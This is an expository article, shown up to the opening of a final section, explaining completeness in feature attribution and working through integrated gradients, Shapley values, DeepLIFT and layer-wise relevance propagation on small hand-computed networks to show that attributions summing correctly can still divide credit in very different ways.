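# Completeness in feature attribution: why attributions that sum exactly to the output can still be unfaithful

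## What does it mean for attributions to sum to the output?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the input's features. For example, a bank's model turns an applicant's income, job history and missed payments into a credit score, and an image classifier turns pixels into a score for the label "dog". An attribution gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. A rejected applicant, for instance, can use these numbers to see which features mattered and by how much.

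An attribution method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features sum exactly to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and a reference output. Several well-known methods are designed to have this property. Integrated gradients accumulates the model's gradient along a line from a reference input to the actual one. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass the output back through a neural network one layer at a time. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features. Completeness does not guarantee that the individual shares are right, because errors in them can cancel out in the sum.

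### The model, the baseline and the sum

The model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and outputs a single number $f(x)$. For a classifier with many labels, $f(x)$ is the score of the one label being explained. The attribution is a vector $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ with one number per feature, and it describes only the model. For example, a large share for income in a credit score reflects how the bank's formula treats income, but does not establish whether a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

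The definition also needs a baseline $x'$, a second input to compare against. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without that cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, uses the baseline to represent the cause's absence and suggests an entirely black image for image models. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the DeepLIFT paper, uses all zeros for handwritten digits, because the background of those images is zero, and the background frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences. It advises choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

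Completeness is then one equation:

$$a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the attributions sum to approximately $f(x)$, and one can read them as shares of the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing such a baseline for this reason.

Some methods compare the input with a whole distribution of baselines, for instance with examples from the training data. Writing $X'$ for a random baseline from that distribution, the equation becomes

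$$a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_n = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X')],$$

so the shares account for the distance between this output and the average output over the baselines. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) states completeness in this form for expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over baselines.

Completeness has several names. Game theorists call it "efficiency", and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) treats the two words as synonyms. Shrikumar and colleagues call it "summation-to-delta", where delta is the difference from the reference output. Lundberg and Lee call it "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a stricter form called conservation, in which the relevance entering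 each layer equals the relevance leaving it, so the total is the same at the input as at the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey all these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and call the equation "the closest the field has to a universal target". The word "completeness" also has other meanings. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues call a circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) complete if it contains all the nodes that the network uses for the task. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues use the word for how well an attribution reveals all the features that carry predictive information.

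### The linear case

In a linear model nobody has to impose completeness. Let $f(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_n x_n$, with a constant $b$ and one weight per feature. Subtract the output at the baseline from the output at the input, and the constant cancels:

$$f(x) - f(x') = w_1(x_1 - x'_1) + \cdots + w_n(x_n - x'_n).$$

The right-hand side is already a sum with one term per feature, so the obvious attribution is $a_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, the weight times the change. With a baseline of zero, this is the coefficient times the value. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that practitioners regularly inspect this product when they debug linear models.

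A second, more experimental way to find out what feature $i$ did is to set it back to its baseline value, keep all the others as they are, and subtract the new output from the old one. The result is the feature's leave-one-out effect. For example, suppose a credit score is $f = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} + 2 \times \text{years in job}$, with income in thousands. If an applicant scores 54 and the baseline applicant scores 46, the attributions must sum to 8.

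| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Baseline | Weight × change | Score after resetting this feature | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 44 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 2 | 0 | −6 | 60 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| Sum | | | | 8 | | 8 |

The shares and the leave-one-out effects agree row by row, and they would agree for any weights, any applicant and any baseline. Resetting income and missed payments together lowers the score by 4 points, which is again the sum of their two shares. If we instead start from the baseline applicant and change one feature at a time to the actual applicant's value, each step changes the score by the amount in the table, whatever the order. This happens because a linear model behaves the same way throughout its domain, so a single score per feature can describe that feature's effect everywhere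 (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022, *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*).

With a distribution of baselines, the attributions sum to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. Suppose the bank adds a second reference applicant, as likely as the first, with an income of 80, one missed payment and seven years in the job, who scores 71. The average reference score is now 58.5, so the shares must add up to −4.5. Each share is the weight times the distance from the average reference value, which comes to 0 for income, −4.5 for missed payments and 0 for years in the job. These numbers are correct, but they explain the distance to a score that neither reference applicant has. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about bank forecasts, where an analyst who uses a distribution of baselines to compare two runs gets an explanation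 of the gap to an expected reference forecast rather than the gap between the runs.

### Why ask for it when the model is not linear?

A neural network's output difference does not come already divided into terms, so requiring attributions to sum to it exactly needs some justification. One justification is that attributions satisfying completeness are in the units of the output, so each can be compared with the total. For a credit score model, those units are points, whereas the gradient with respect to income is in points per thousand dollars and a ranking of features has no units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, argue that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning: the size is the amount the feature contributed to the change in output, and the sign is the direction. Most users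 read the numbers this way, but completeness constrains only their total, so the interpretation of each attribution needs separate support.

A complete attribution also divides the whole change in the output from its baseline value among the features, leaving no remainder. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this most useful when people use the score as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums, and less useful when the model only has to pick the top label. They call completeness a "sanity check" that the accounting is somewhat comprehensive.

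The argument that did most to set these methods apart from plain gradients concerns saturation, where the output has stopped responding to a feature that had already done its work. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is 0 at $x = 0$, climbs to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen by 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have raised it. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0, and so is the gradient times the input, another common attribution. Both methods report that the only feature in the model contributed nothing. Under completeness the attribution has to be 1, since there is nowhere else for the difference to go.

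With several features, completeness doesn't determine how the change in output is divided among them. Suppose only $x_1$ differs from the baseline and the output has changed. Completeness requires the shares to have a nonzero sum, but it allows the whole sum to be assigned to $x_2$, which did not change. Sundararajan and colleagues had written that completeness implies a nonzero share for the one feature that changed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this claim in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. The implication holds for integrated gradients, because that method assigns zero to every feature that equals its baseline value, but it fails for attribution methods in general. The protection against missing a saturated feature therefore depends on both completeness and the method that produces the shares.

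Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-input version of saturation that amounts to $f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. Either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1. The gradient is zero for both features, and this time the leave-one-out effects are zero too, because the output stays at 1 when only one feature is reset. Resetting both drops it to 0. A complete attribution has to distribute 1 between the two features, and since they play identical roles, the natural split is one half each. Shrikumar and colleagues count this as a success, and attributing zero to both features would indeed seem to leave out something important. But unlike in the linear case, the attributions don't match the leave-one-out effects, since each feature gets one half even though removing it alone doesn't change the output.

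### Costs and gains

The requirement is older than machine learning. One problem in cooperative game theory is how to divide a group's joint gain among its players, given what every subgroup could have gained on its own. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution, the Shapley value, satisfies four axioms, including efficiency. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) defines efficiency as the requirement that the players' shares sum to the difference between what the full group achieves and what the empty group achieves. The cost-sharing problem is similar, but divides a cost instead of a gain. Several agents have demands, a function gives the cost of meeting them all, and each agent pays a share. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Shapley worked out a rule for demands that vary continuously.

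In feature attribution, features replace the agents, feature values replace their demands, and the model's output replaces the cost. The baseline corresponds to zero demand. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe SHAP as an import of the Shapley value and integrated gradients as an import of the Aumann–Shapley rule. An earlier import of this kind came from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who, according to Sarpong and Commey, explained individual classifications by contributions that sum to the actual output minus the expected output.

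Cost sharing differs from feature attribution in its assumptions and its purpose. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, theorists of cost sharing assume that serving more demand never costs less, so every agent's share is zero or positive. A network's output can rise or fall as a feature increases, so both positive and negative shares are normal. A cost-sharing rule also has to divide the whole bill, because somebody must pay it, and the choice among divisions that do so is largely a matter of fairness. A prediction doesn't have to be covered in this way, and users want to know how it depends on a feature. That is closer to a matter of fact, and a rule for dividing costs fairly need not give the right answer.

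### Faithfulness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. It gives the example of American lenders, who must by law send rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The notice lists individual reasons, so if those are wrong, it doesn't help the applicant that the underlying attributions sum to the correct total.

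Testing faithfulness requires changing the input and observing the output, and the result depends on the change. Potyka and colleagues show this with a single-feature classifier that outputs a high probability when the feature is far from zero in either direction, as an anomaly detector might. At $x = -0.5$ the probability is about 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers it to 0.50, but raising $x$ to 1 increases it to about 0.73. No single signed number can agree with both effects. An attribution is therefore faithful only with respect to a specified kind of change, and only if its numbers agree with how such changes affect the output. The change might be a tiny change to one feature, the reset of one feature to its baseline value (the leave-one-out effect), or the removal of a group of features.

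Researchers have not agreed on which change should count. Potyka and colleagues found no universally accepted definition of faithfulness. Four years later, Shanklin and colleagues call it "incompletely specified" and prove that established measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also note that some papers use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness. This is unfortunate because completeness, as defined by the equation above, only requires attributions to match the change in output when the entire input is replaced with the baseline. For the two saturated features, that replacement changes the output from 1 to 0, so attributions of 1/2 and 1/2, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4 all satisfy completeness.

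## How do the four main methods reach an exact sum?

Integrated gradients, Shapley values, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation each come with a short proof that their shares add up. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how the proofs work and how far apart the resulting shares can be. It has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = g - r.$$

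For non-negative inputs, the output is the smaller of the two. When $x_1$ is larger, $f = x_1 - (x_1 - x_2) = x_2$. Otherwise $r$ is 0 and $f = x_1$. A lender might use this formula to cap a loan at the smaller of what the applicant's income supports and what the collateral covers. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network for the same function to compare their own rules.

At the input $(3, 1)$, $g = 3$, $r = 2$ and the output is 1. At the baseline $(0, 0)$, all three are 0, so the shares must sum to 1. Resetting $x_1$ gives $f(0, 1) = 0$, and resetting $x_2$ gives $f(3, 0) = 0$, so each feature has a leave-one-out effect of 1 and the two effects sum to 2. Any complete attribution must therefore differ from the leave-one-out effect for at least one feature.

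### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients collects the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The points on this line are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the share of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

This is the average gradient for that feature along the line, times the amount by which the feature changed.

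Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $\varphi(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output at each point on the line. As $\alpha$ increases, feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the shares on the right. The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, so a different path can change the individual shares but not their sum.

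Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling operations. But the gradient has to exist almost everywhere on the line itself, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, the minimum has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, which is true at every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Software then uses a convention for the slope of ReLU at zero. $x_1$ gets the whole output if that slope is 0, and each feature gets half if it is 1/2.

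This difficulty does not arise for the input $(3, 1)$. Every point on the line has the form $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the larger feature, $f = x_2$, and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The shares are $3 \times 0 = 0$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$.

A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points, which Sundararajan and colleagues place at the ends of $m$ equal steps. One step is enough for the minimum, because the gradient is constant along the line. It is not enough for the saturating network $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section, whose gradient between the baseline 0 and the input 2 is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. A single step uses only the gradient at $x = 2$, so it returns 0 instead of the correct 1.

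| Steps | Points on the sloping half | Computed share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 21 | 10 | 0.952 | 4.8% |
| 101 | 50 | 0.990 | 1.0% |

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because that network is highly nonlinear. The placement of the points also affects the error. When Shrikumar and colleagues compared integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, they evaluated the gradient in the middle of each interval instead of at its end. On the saturating network, this gives exactly 1 with only ten intervals, because five midpoints fall on each half of the line.

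### Shapley values

Shapley values need only the model's outputs, not its gradients. They start from a value function $v(S)$, which gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are treated as present. The simplest choice keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and the others at their baseline values. If $N$ is the set of all features, then $v(N) = f(x)$ and $v(\varnothing) = f(x')$.

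Let the features join one at a time, and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment it joins. This change is the feature's marginal contribution. If they join in the order $1, 2, \ldots, n$, the contributions add up to

$$[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})] + \cdots + [v(N) - v(N \setminus \{n\})] = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

Every intermediate value appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last value minus the first remains. Changing the order can change the contributions but not their total. The Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all $n!$ orders. Since the contributions have the same total in every order, their averages also have that total.

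Many orders share the same features before $i$, so one can group them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* gives the grouped formula, which in the notation used here is

$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\, [v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange those features and $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways to arrange the features after $i$.

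In the example, $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = f(3, 0) = 0$, $v(\{2\}) = f(0, 1) = 0$ and $v(\{1, 2\}) = 1$. Whichever feature joins first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so the averages over the two orders are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The two proofs are closely related because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, each order corresponds to a path that changes one feature at a time. With $x_1$ first, the path goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$ and then to $(3, 1)$, and the output rises only in the second step. With $x_2$ first, the path goes through $(0, 1)$, and the output rises only while $x_1$ is changing. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$. Everywhere on that line after the origin, $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, so the method gives $x_2$ all the credit.

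The telescoping argument depends only on the two end values of $v$. SHAP, for example, uses the model's expected output given the features in $S$, so $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. Changing what "absent" means in this way can alter every share, but the proof still holds.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's value for every subset of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ subsets. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so people estimate Shapley values instead. The estimates sum exactly, even after a single draw, if each draw is a random order of all the features and is used to credit every feature. Shapley sampling values, one of the estimators that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* describes, are estimated separately for each feature, so their errors may not cancel and the sum may not be exact.

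Kernel SHAP, which the same paper introduced, fits a linear model to the values of the subsets by weighted least squares. A subset with $s$ of the $n$ features has the weight

$$\frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n - s)}.$$

The denominator is zero for the empty and the full set, so their weights are infinite and the fit must match their values exactly. The shares therefore sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. In the example, the subsets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ both have weight 1/2 and value 0, so the fit minimises $\tfrac12 a_1^2 + \tfrac12 a_2^2$ subject to $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. The solution is again one half each.

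### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT requires access to the inside of the network. It runs the model once on the baseline and once on the input, and records the difference $\Delta t = t - t'$ for every neuron $t$. If a difference in neuron $x$ contributes $C_{xt}$ to the difference in a later neuron $t$, the multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

$$m_{xt} = \frac{C_{xt}}{\Delta x}.$$

A multiplier resembles a gradient, except that it covers the whole finite step from the baseline value to the actual one.

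Two rules supply the multipliers for neighbouring neurons. In a linear layer the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear function of one input, such as $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the Rescale rule uses the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta x$. A chain rule then carries the multipliers back through the layers. If the inputs $x_i$ feed the neurons $y_j$, which feed $z$, then

$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}.$$

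To see that the total survives, suppose the contributions of all $x_i$ to each $y_j$ sum to $\Delta y_j$, and the contributions of all $y_j$ to $z$ sum to $\Delta z$. Then

$$\sum_i m_{x_i z}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z} \sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\, \Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z}\, \Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

The rules guarantee the exact sum between neighbouring layers, and applying them layer by layer extends it to the input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier preprint on DeepLIFT, required the exact sum for any set of neurons that is just sufficient to determine the output. In the example, the hidden neurons $g$ and $r$ are such a set, and their contributions are 3 and −2.

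Under the Rescale rule, $\Delta g = 3$ comes from $\Delta x_1 = 3$, a multiplier of 1. The second ReLU receives a difference of $3 - 1 = 2$ and outputs a difference of 2, so its multiplier is 1 as well. Adding up the routes gives:

- for $x_1$, $1$ through $g$ and $-1$ through $r$, a total of 0;
- for $x_2$, $(-1) \times 1 \times (-1) = 1$ through $r$.

Multiplying by the differences gives shares of $(0, 1)$. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because $x_2$ affects the output only by cancelling part of $x_1$ inside the second neuron, and without $x_1$ it would have nothing to cancel.

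Their RevealCancel rule addresses this by separating the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input difference. Write $h$ for the neuron's input, $h'$ for its baseline value, and $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ for the two parts. With $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function, the positive part receives

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(h' + \Delta^+) - \sigma(h')\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(h' + \Delta^- + \Delta^+) - \sigma(h' + \Delta^-)\big],$$

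which is its average effect when it arrives before and after the negative part. The formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the two signs. When one adds them, the mixed terms cancel and leave $\sigma(h' + \Delta^+ + \Delta^-) - \sigma(h')$, the neuron's full output difference. It is the telescoping argument again, applied to two players inside a single neuron.

For the second ReLU, $\Delta^+ = 3$ comes from $x_1$ and $\Delta^- = -1$ from $x_2$. The positive part receives $\tfrac12(3 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 2.5$, and the negative part receives $\tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 3) = -0.5$. Because $r$ enters the output with a minus sign, these values become −2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Adding the 3 that $x_1$ contributes through $g$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$.

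These are also the Shapley values, but RevealCancel only approximates them in general, because all inputs on the same side of a neuron share one multiplier. For the single neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with the same input and baseline, the output is 3. Both inputs push it up, so RevealCancel splits the 3 in proportion to them, giving $(2.25, 0.75)$. The Shapley values are $(2.5, 0.5)$, because $x_1$ alone raises the output to 2 while $x_2$ alone leaves it at 0.

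Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend using RevealCancel everywhere. When a neuron stays below its threshold, its input may be noise. Rescale then assigns that input no importance, whereas RevealCancel may credit its positive and negative parts separately. In their simulated DNA task, using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer reduced the noise. Attributions from any mix of the two rules still sum exactly, because the proof only requires each rule to preserve the total locally.

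Another variant, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's multipliers. The result may differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. In the example, every component is either linear or a function of one input, so its Shapley values equal the linear and Rescale contributions. Deep SHAP therefore returns $(0, 1)$, while the exact Shapley values for the same baseline are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

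### Layer-wise relevance propagation

While DeepLIFT passes multipliers back through the network, layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the shares themselves. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output neuron equal to $f(x)$. Each neuron $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ into messages $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to the neurons that feed it, and each neuron $i$ adds up the messages it receives. If every neuron passes on exactly what it has, then

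$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_j R_j,$$

which is conservation. Repeating this step down to the input makes the shares sum to $f(x)$. There is no explicit baseline in the argument. The result agrees with completeness whenever the output at the baseline is zero, as it is here.

Conservation does not determine the messages, and Bach and colleagues present the method as a set of constraints that different rules can satisfy. Their basic rule, commonly called the z rule, divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed in the forward pass. Neuron $i$ sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, whose total input is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ with a bias term $b_j$. The message back is

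$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

In the example, the output neuron has relevance 1 and receives 3 from $g$ and −2 from $r$, so $g$ gets relevance 3 and $r$ gets −2. $g$ passes all of its relevance to $x_1$. The neuron $r$ received 3 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, a total of 2, so it passes $\tfrac32 \times (-2) = -3$ to $x_1$ and $-\tfrac12 \times (-2) = 1$ to $x_2$. The final shares are $3 - 3 = 0$ for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

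This network has no biases. If neuron $j$ has a bias $b_j$, its messages sum to $R_j(1 - b_j / z_j)$, because the bias contributes to $z_j$ but receives no message. For the earlier neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with output 3, the z rule gives $(3, 1)$, which sums to 1 more than the output because the bias is negative. If the bias were +1, the output would be 5 and the shares would still be $(3, 1)$, so the sum would be 1 too low. Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's relevance over the inputs if necessary. In the first case, dividing the surplus equally gives $(2.5, 0.5)$, which sums to 3.

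The ratio $z_{ij}/z_j$ can become arbitrarily large when the positive and negative inputs to a neuron nearly cancel. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The stabilizer also absorbs some of the relevance. Without biases, a neuron with positive $z_j$ passes on only the fraction $z_j / (z_j + \varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the example's shares become about 0.005 and 0.985, for a total of 0.990. With $\varepsilon = 1$, they are 0.125 and 0.333, so more than half of the output is lost. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets $\varepsilon = 1$ for the fully connected layer of its tissue classifiers, though the amount absorbed depends on the size of the $z_j$ in that layer.

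Bach and colleagues also give a rule that avoids small denominators without a stabilizer. It distributes a fraction $\alpha$ of the relevance over the positive contributions and the remaining fraction $\beta = 1 - \alpha$ over the negative ones. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive it for neurons with non-negative inputs:

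$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j,$$

where $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that it conserves relevance in networks with one layer of ReLUs whose outputs the network simply adds up, provided the biases are zero or negative. The condition on the biases matters. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)$ is active at $x_1 = 0.5$ purely because of its positive bias, so it has no positive input to which it could pass its relevance.

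The example's output layer subtracts $r$, so that proof doesn't cover it, but the calculation still works. Only $g$ has a positive weight to the output, so it receives all of the relevance, which then passes to $x_1$, giving shares of $(1, 0)$. The feature $x_2$ also raises the output, but through two negative weights in a row, and the z+ rule passes no relevance through the first. For non-negative inputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ gives the same outputs, but the z+ rule would then assign $(0, 1)$. Applying the rule through many layers of a deep network causes further problems.

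### The splits side by side

| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, z rule | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, z+ rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rows agree because the three methods perform the same calculation in a ReLU network without biases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every neuron by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, and integrated gradients reduces to the gradient times the input. The Rescale rule also reduces to this product, because the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta x$ for an active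 ReLU equals its slope. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules for relevance propagation, without the stabilizer, are equivalent to the same product up to a scaling factor. With the bias of −1 from the single-neuron example, the z rule gives $(3, 1)$, while the other two methods give $(2.25, 0.75)$.

The remaining differences come from the part of the output that needs both features. Neither feature produces any output alone, so the whole output of 1 is an interaction effect. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that fourteen methods, including all those in the table, can be written as weighted sums of features' independent effects and such interaction effects. Shapley values divide the interaction equally, integrated gradients here gives all of it to $x_2$, and leave-one-out credits each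 feature with all of it, which is why its effects sum to 2. Deng and colleagues also propose that a faithful method should distribute each interaction entirely among the features that take part in it. By their assessment, integrated gradients, the Rescale rule and Shapley values all meet this requirement, but it doesn't fix the proportions, so it can't show whether $(0, 1)$ or $(0.5, 0.5)$ is better.

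Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the mirror image of this case and call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". A user study for *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* offers some evidence of what people prefer. In it, 52 participants divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where the best individual score determined the profit. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The paper reports that people's answers agreed much more closely with Shapley values than with the competing methods, both in this task and in one other. But the participants had to assign credit, so the study shows only which divisions they found reasonable.

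### What a check on the sum detects

Since the total is known in advance, anyone can check whether the computed shares add up to it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend doing this for integrated gradients and using more steps if the sum doesn't match. For the saturating network, the single-step result would fail this check.

However, a matching sum doesn't prove that the integration has converged. Let $s(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and consider $s(x_1) - s(x_2)$ at $(2, 2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The correct integrated gradients are 1 and −1. A single step gives 0 and 0, which still add up to the correct total of 0 because the two errors cancel.

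For Shapley values, checking the sum is informative only if the estimator could have missed the total. This can happen when each feature's value is estimated separately, so a discrepancy means there are too few samples. Kernel SHAP constrains the attributions to sum to the total, so the check can't detect sampling error. Suppose the regression in the example doesn't include the subset $\{2\}$. It fits $a_1 = 0$ to the one value it has and assigns the rest of the total to $x_2$. The result, $(0, 1)$, has the correct sum, but each attribution is off by 0.5.

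The check is most useful for rules that propagate through a network, where a single faulty component can make the total wrong. If an implementation dropped the minus sign in front of $r$, the z rule's shares would become $(6, -1)$, which sum to 5. A less obvious case is the maximum of several inputs, for which Shrikumar and colleagues leave open how best to propagate contributions beyond using the gradient. When the inputs to $\max(x_1, x_2)$ change from the baseline $(2, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, the output rises from 2 to 3. The gradient at the input is $(0, 1)$, so using it as the multiplier assigns 3 to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$. The sum is three times the change in output, so the check shows that the rule is unsuitable for this baseline.

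The shares also won't add up if they are compared with the wrong output. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the score before a classifier's final sigmoid or softmax function, not the probability after it. For softmax, they may also subtract each feature's average contribution over all classes. The shares then sum to the change in the class score minus the average change over all classes. In one comparison in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, DeepLIFT explained a score normalised this way, while SHAP explained the model's final output. Both can be complete, but their shares are in different units and sum to different totals.

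Montavon and colleagues ran this check on a network with 400 hidden neurons, which they trained to output 100 if an image contained a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting larger digit, and 0 if it didn't. For each of several methods, they plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the output over many images. With their layer-by-layer rules, the sum matched the output, as the proofs predict. With a simpler method, which approximates the whole network by its gradient at a nearby point where the output is almost zero, the sum fell short by a large fraction of the output. The shortfall comes from the higher-order terms that this approximation leaves out, so it can occur without a bug in the code.

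With relevance propagation, adding up the relevance after every layer also shows where a discrepancy arises. For the example with $\varepsilon = 1$, the totals are 1 at the output, 0.5 at the hidden neurons and 0.458 at the inputs. Most of the loss occurs in the output layer, where 3 and −2 nearly cancel and the stabilizer of 1 is as large as the sum it is added to. The formulas above give the amount that biases and stabilizers absorb at each neuron, so any further discrepancy points to an error in the implementation.

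## Why does a correct total leave the individual shares open?

Completeness is a single equation, and an attribution for $n$ features has $n$ unknowns. If an attribution satisfies the equation, so does that attribution plus any vector whose entries sum to zero. For an image of 10,000 pixels, one can choose 9,999 of the shares freely and set the last one to make the total correct. Explaining more predictions doesn't help, because each adds one equation and another $n$ unknowns.

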